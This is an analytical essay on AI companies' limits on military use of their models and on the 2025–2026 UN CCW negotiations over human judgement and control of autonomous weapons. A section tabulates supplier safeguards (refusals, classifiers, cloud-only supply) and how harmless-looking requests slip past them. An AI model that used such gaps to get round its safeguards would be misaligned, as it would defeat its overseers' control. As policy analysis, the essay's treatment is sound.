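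OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute with Anthropic came to a head. It said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published barred the model from independently directing them only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" judgement and allows approved weapons to select their own targets, the clause may prohibit very little on its own.

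As further safeguards, OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud and not aboard weapons, keep its own safety software in place, and involve employees with security clearances. It also said the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so a weaker directive later would not loosen the contract's terms. The contract would then keep the 2023 standard, which leaves much unspecified.

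The June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that forces depend on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell, in its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Fudan University cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links the clause directly to the Anthropic dispute.

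It is unclear whether the words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" apply only to modifying a system or also to preventing its use. If they apply only to modification, any stop that a supplier controls is forbidden. If they apply to both, the Pentagon could accept a model that refuses certain tasks, provided it knew about the refusals and approved them before delivery.

### What a supplier can see and stop

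An AI company can limit military use of its model in several ways, though each covers only part of an attack. It can set limits in its contract, train the model to refuse some requests, control where the model runs, or use a *classifier*, a separate program that scans requests and answers for forbidden uses.

| Limit | What it can see | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Nothing while an operation is under way | Further supply, once a breach comes to light | Secret uses, and uses the wording permits |
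| Refusal by the model | The text and images in a request | One answer | Harmless-looking steps, or the same request to another company's model |
| Classifier | Traffic that passes through it | An answer, or a user's access | Uses that look like ordinary work |
| Cloud-only supply | Where the model runs | A model operating aboard a drone with no link | Planning done before the launch |

Suppose a planner asks a model to merge two hundred reports into a list of roads where army lorries have been seen. This is ordinary intelligence work, so a classifier would be unlikely to flag it. Another program then loads the list into drones that search those roads without a communications link. The model's output helps determine where the drones search, even though the model does not run aboard a weapon or fire one. Davidovic warned about this kind of influence.

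A stricter classifier would catch more of these cases but interrupt a lot of legitimate work. In an invented example, 100,000 military requests arrive in a day, and ten of them would help a weapon choose targets by itself. If the classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 99,990, it flags about 509 requests, fewer than 2% of them correctly. The company's staff would have to review the flagged requests, often without clearance to learn what they were for.

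The Pentagon's worry about such controls is reasonable. A system that refuses a request in the middle of a missile attack can get people killed, and an enemy might steal a switch held by a company. Voters who disagree with the policy behind the refusal cannot remove the company's executives. But a manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. The government can look for another supplier, or build its own system and take responsibility for how well it works.

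Even a limit that works perfectly does not give anyone at the company a commander's control over an attack. A commander can ask for new imagery of the target area, wait for an ambulance to leave, choose a smaller munition or cancel the attack, and has a legal duty to consider all of these. The company can only withhold its product, usually without knowing about the particular attack. The fact that the software did not refuse a request is not evidence that the target is lawful.

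The company knows how its model fails, and may have measured how often it mistakes a lorry for a launcher or leaves an old report out of a summary. The officials who conduct the senior review could require those figures before they approve a weapon, and could set its operating limits to account for the known failures. Settling the limits at that stage would also answer much of the Pentagon's objection, because commanders would know before an operation what the system will refuse to do.

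## The United Nations text on human judgement and control

Governments have been trying to agree on limits that would apply more widely than a Pentagon directive, which covers one country's forces, or a supplier's contract, which covers its customers. They are doing so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular arms, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023, they told a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding (United Nations, 2025). The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, chaired by Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. It worked from a single draft, which he revised as governments commented.

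### Which weapons the text covers

The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. It also counts if people use it only to damage objects, which makes the word "lethal" misleading. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) recommended deleting the word.

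The text covers the Harpy and a drone that searches a road for army lorries, but not Lavender or Maven, because with those systems a person orders each attack. It therefore does not address an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record on the last day of the talks that the final version should be read as covering what a system "is capable of", whatever its makers designed it for. By that reading, a Phalanx gun would seem to count even while its crew keep it out of automatic mode.

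The chair also made almost the same distinction as the Pentagon between a "specific group of targets" that people have identified and a category of targets. The text covers weapons that select what to hit within a category.

### Five measures in the December draft

The central sentence of the December draft, in paragraph 6 of its third part, states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The draft of November 2024 was stricter. It included a prohibition on using weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December draft, a year later, replaced that prohibition with the statement of need, followed in paragraph 7 by five measures that states "should" take.

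The first is to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and have a human assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics. The assessment must cover the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. However, the draft does not specify when the assessment must happen or limit how many attacks it may cover, so an officer could make it once, before launch.

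Those responsible for using the weapon must also be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the "number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". A limit on autonomous engagements makes sense only if the weapon may carry out some without a person approving each one. The draft gives no figures for these limits. A commander who allowed 50 attacks in six hours would have set a limit, but it would be hard to show that anyone could anticipate the effects.

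Under the third measure, the system must be unable to modify its mission parameters significantly during a mission "without human intervention", including through machine learning in real time. This is the only measure that makes a weapon refer a decision back to a person, and it applies only to changes in the mission, so a strike within the approved parameters needs no referral. Which changes count as significant is open to argument. The medical vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues imagined, which took a 7% detour without permission, might be allowed, but a munition that followed a radar two kilometres outside its area probably would not be.

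States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. Because of the "and/or", a timer can replace an off switch, so a weapon with no communications link can comply.

Finally, states should keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and use it only against "military objects". The usual legal term is "military objective", which includes a house that soldiers are using as a command post. The ICRC takes the clause to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Because people are not objects, the clause, read literally, would also have prohibited aiming these weapons at soldiers.

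None of the five measures requires a person to approve each attack. The drone that searches five kilometres of road for army lorries for 30 minutes, without a link to its crew, meets all five even though nobody sees the lorry before the drone hits it. An officer makes the legal assessment before launch, and the drone may attack only once, cannot change its own search area and disarms itself when the time runs out.

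Other paragraphs might still forbid the launch. The draft prohibits using a weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and they may well be unable to do so on a public road with ambulances and farm traffic. This prohibition could protect people on that road more than the whole list in paragraph 7.

A duty to approve every attack would also have conflicted with the draft's definition, because a weapon that waits for approval does not engage targets without human intervention. The ICRC does not derive such a duty from existing law either. It told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September session.

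### "Human judgement and control" becomes "control and human judgement"

The chair circulated a full draft report on 7 July 2026. Paragraph 36 now contained both the central sentence and the measures. As China later read it out, the sentence required "human judgment and control with regard to" these weapons, to uphold compliance with international law. The sentence no longer included "context-appropriate", and the text made clear that constant direct control was not necessary. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the measures still included a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, human control over changes to the mission, and deactivation. The draft dropped the restriction to military objects.

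Early in the final session, the chair proposed dividing the paragraph and reversing its main phrase to read "control and human judgment". Under the next sentence, human beings would exercise such control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law.

Israel supported the reversal. Its delegate argued that presenting "human judgment and control" as a single concept invites people to read it as ongoing human control over the system while it operates. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had made a related objection in 2025. It opposed combining the terms "in a single package" because states understood them differently, and it wanted the group to spell out existing law and specific measures instead. Austria replied that the term did not go "too far away" from concepts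 already in the law.

Britain accepted the new word order for another reason. Its delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require, but that the judgement must remain human. Pakistan warned that if only judgement is called human, the text "invites the reading" that a machine could control itself. Its delegate pointed out that it is people who limit the area and duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Norway called the reversal "a major concession", and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" linked to both "judgement" and "control".

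The dispute matters for automated blocking. Under the July wording, a program that blocks unlawful attacks is a tool people use to exercise control. The reversed wording makes it easier for a government to argue that the program itself supplies the control, and that the human judgement came earlier, when somebody approved the software. Greece thought the sentence that follows the phrase in the text removed the ambiguity, because it stated that human beings exercise the control. That seems grammatically right, but the phrase is short and will probably be quoted in manuals and speeches without that sentence.

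### Determining the law, or being able to act on it

The more practical argument was about the words "provided they determine". Norway objected that this wording could make a determination before activation enough in every case. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, armed forces must take constant care, which can require them to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could meet its duty by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards.

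Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operates. Singapore answered that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return. It added that an autonomous weapon's onboard software, unlike a distant operator, could still abort an attack at any time.

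Norway replied that Ireland's wording need not mean constant control, only that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This reading is sensible, and what it requires depends on the weapon. A ship's crew can make nearly all the necessary judgements before switching on a gun over empty sea. Someone who sends a drone along a public road for half an hour may need to make another judgement twenty minutes in, and cannot act on it without a link to the drone.

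Israel raised the opposite objection, that existing law does not require a human determination for each use and that the paragraph should concern the legal result instead of the process that leads to it. On this view, software that reliably blocked unlawful attacks would be enough. Norway and the ICRC start from the duties of the people who plan and carry out attacks, and in their view a lawful result does not show that anyone performed those duties.

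Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. Israel wanted them introduced with "can include, where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, though the details would differ from case to case, and remarked that they were already quite general. The measures set no maximum area or duration.

China's position on human control was not entirely consistent. Its delegate called human control the core of the provision and was willing to return to the July phrase, but found limits on scale, duration and area "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the limit on types of target. China worried that the clause on changes to the mission would require constant human control and rule out authorization in advance. It also proposed building in deactivation "as needed". A weapon could therefore satisfy the phrase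 China preferred with very few of the limits that give that phrase meaning.

The chair's proposal had also dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed this, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored. Norway said that requiring fresh authorization after a set number of attacks is a very practical way to keep a weapon's use consistent with its commander's intent. Of all the measures, this limit comes closest to regular human approval.

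### The report of 4 September 2026

On Friday 4 September the delegates suspended their meeting, agreed to stop the clock and moved to another room. They adopted the report by consensus that night. The official date is 4 September, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The main phrase no longer has "human" before "control". On the final afternoon, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. The chair used the same pair of terms when he presented the report a week later, and said that it specifies how such control and judgement are exercised, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's summary has "human control and judgment",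 which is a fair account of what many states meant but does not show the change that the organization's delegate had argued against.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | The same | International law applicable in armed conflict |
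| Regard for ethics | Yes | Yes | No |
| References to design and development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty not to make, stockpile or transfer unlawful weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No | Yes | No |

Human Rights Watch says the change in the second row narrows the requirement from all international law to IHL alone. That may overstate the loss, because the chair summarized the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording the United States had suggested. Norway's delegate understood this to include human rights law, as far as it applies in war.

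The chair removed the paragraph on the duty not to make or transfer unlawful weapons and left the subject to future negotiations. In a United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the decision.

The deletion in the last row would matter most to an officer with a new weapon, because people cannot anticipate the effects of a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The ICRC had pointed out that in the July draft this clause supported the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects. Some of its substance survived in the report, which the chair said still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But a commander might understand in general how a drone recognizes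 lorries without being able to predict when it will mistake a bus for one. An investigator would also find it harder to reconstruct an attack if nobody had to make it traceable.

Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Austria complained more generally that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Switzerland had warned on 3 September that the draft was already a minimum and that further deletions could endanger the whole package. The report still matters because, after more than a decade of talks, governments that disagree about much else accepted a common description of these weapons and a requirement of human judgement.

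They did not accept new law. Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no legal obligations and that the main phrase sets no standard beyond existing IHL. It also understood the clause on mission changes to allow weapons to navigate and protect themselves within parameters a human had approved. Turkey cited this clause as 36(d), but in July paragraph 36 had contained the entire provision on human control. Paragraphs were added and removed between versions, so the versions are better compared by content than by paragraph number.

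### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

In August 2026 the ICRC urged governments to adopt the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but called for two additions. One would restore the restriction to military objectives by nature. The other would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording echoes the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

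The ICRC gives three reasons for the ban. First, it finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations against civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Second, the weapons could spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Third, experience with other arms suggests that armed groups, criminals or terrorists would acquire or modify them.

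The argument from combat is the strongest, because the measures on the UN's list, like the limits a drone crew can set before launch, do little to protect someone who surrenders. The risk to police work is real, but it depends on what governments later do with the weapons, and the CCW mainly concerns armed conflict. Misuse is a reason to control production and transfer too, which the adopted report leaves out.

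A ban on targeting people would not protect everyone who surrenders. It would not cover the drone on the road, which looks for lorries and could still kill the soldiers standing beside theirs with their hands up. The restriction to military objectives by nature has a similar limit, but it helps civilians considerably. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying passengers. A weapon programmed to attack such buses would have to detect how each one is being used at the time, whereas a tank remains a military objective whoever is in it. The restriction would also rule out sending an autonomous weapon to choose a target at an ordinary petrol station.

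Human Rights Watch agrees that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, and wants explicit references to human rights law. It told delegates in September that both additions could wait for treaty negotiations. That was probably a wise tactic, given how much of the text was lost that week even without them.

### November 2026

The expert group recommended that the parties to the CCW endorse the elements at the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva and decide there by consensus how the work should continue. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, which is a majority of the parties but far from consensus.

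At the preparatory meeting, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It called human control an important part of complying with the law, but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. In practice this would let each government judge its own control. Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Austria thought another round of discussion would solve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate based on the September elements. China called for a mandate that everyone could accept.

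Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed hardest at the conference for governments to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. That week the ICRC warned in a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that states had to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase the UN drafts had avoided. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

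Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that talks on a treaty mandate collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Jurist gives the United States a larger part in the failure, reporting that American delegates favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons.

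The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. They will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting ends. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted.

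The new mandate goes further than the old one because it lets the group write an agreement, not just its possible elements. But any of the 128 parties can block the text, and then its legal form. A government that opposes binding rules can therefore take part for two years, negotiate weaker limits and then refuse a treaty. Supporters may accept further deletions to keep such a government in the talks, as they did in September.

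They could also write a treaty among themselves, as governments did with anti-personnel mines after the CCW failed to ban them. Russia has said that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty could ban targeting people, set a maximum search time and require users to keep a link to the weapon wherever civilians are likely to be. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and Russia and the United States probably would not join.
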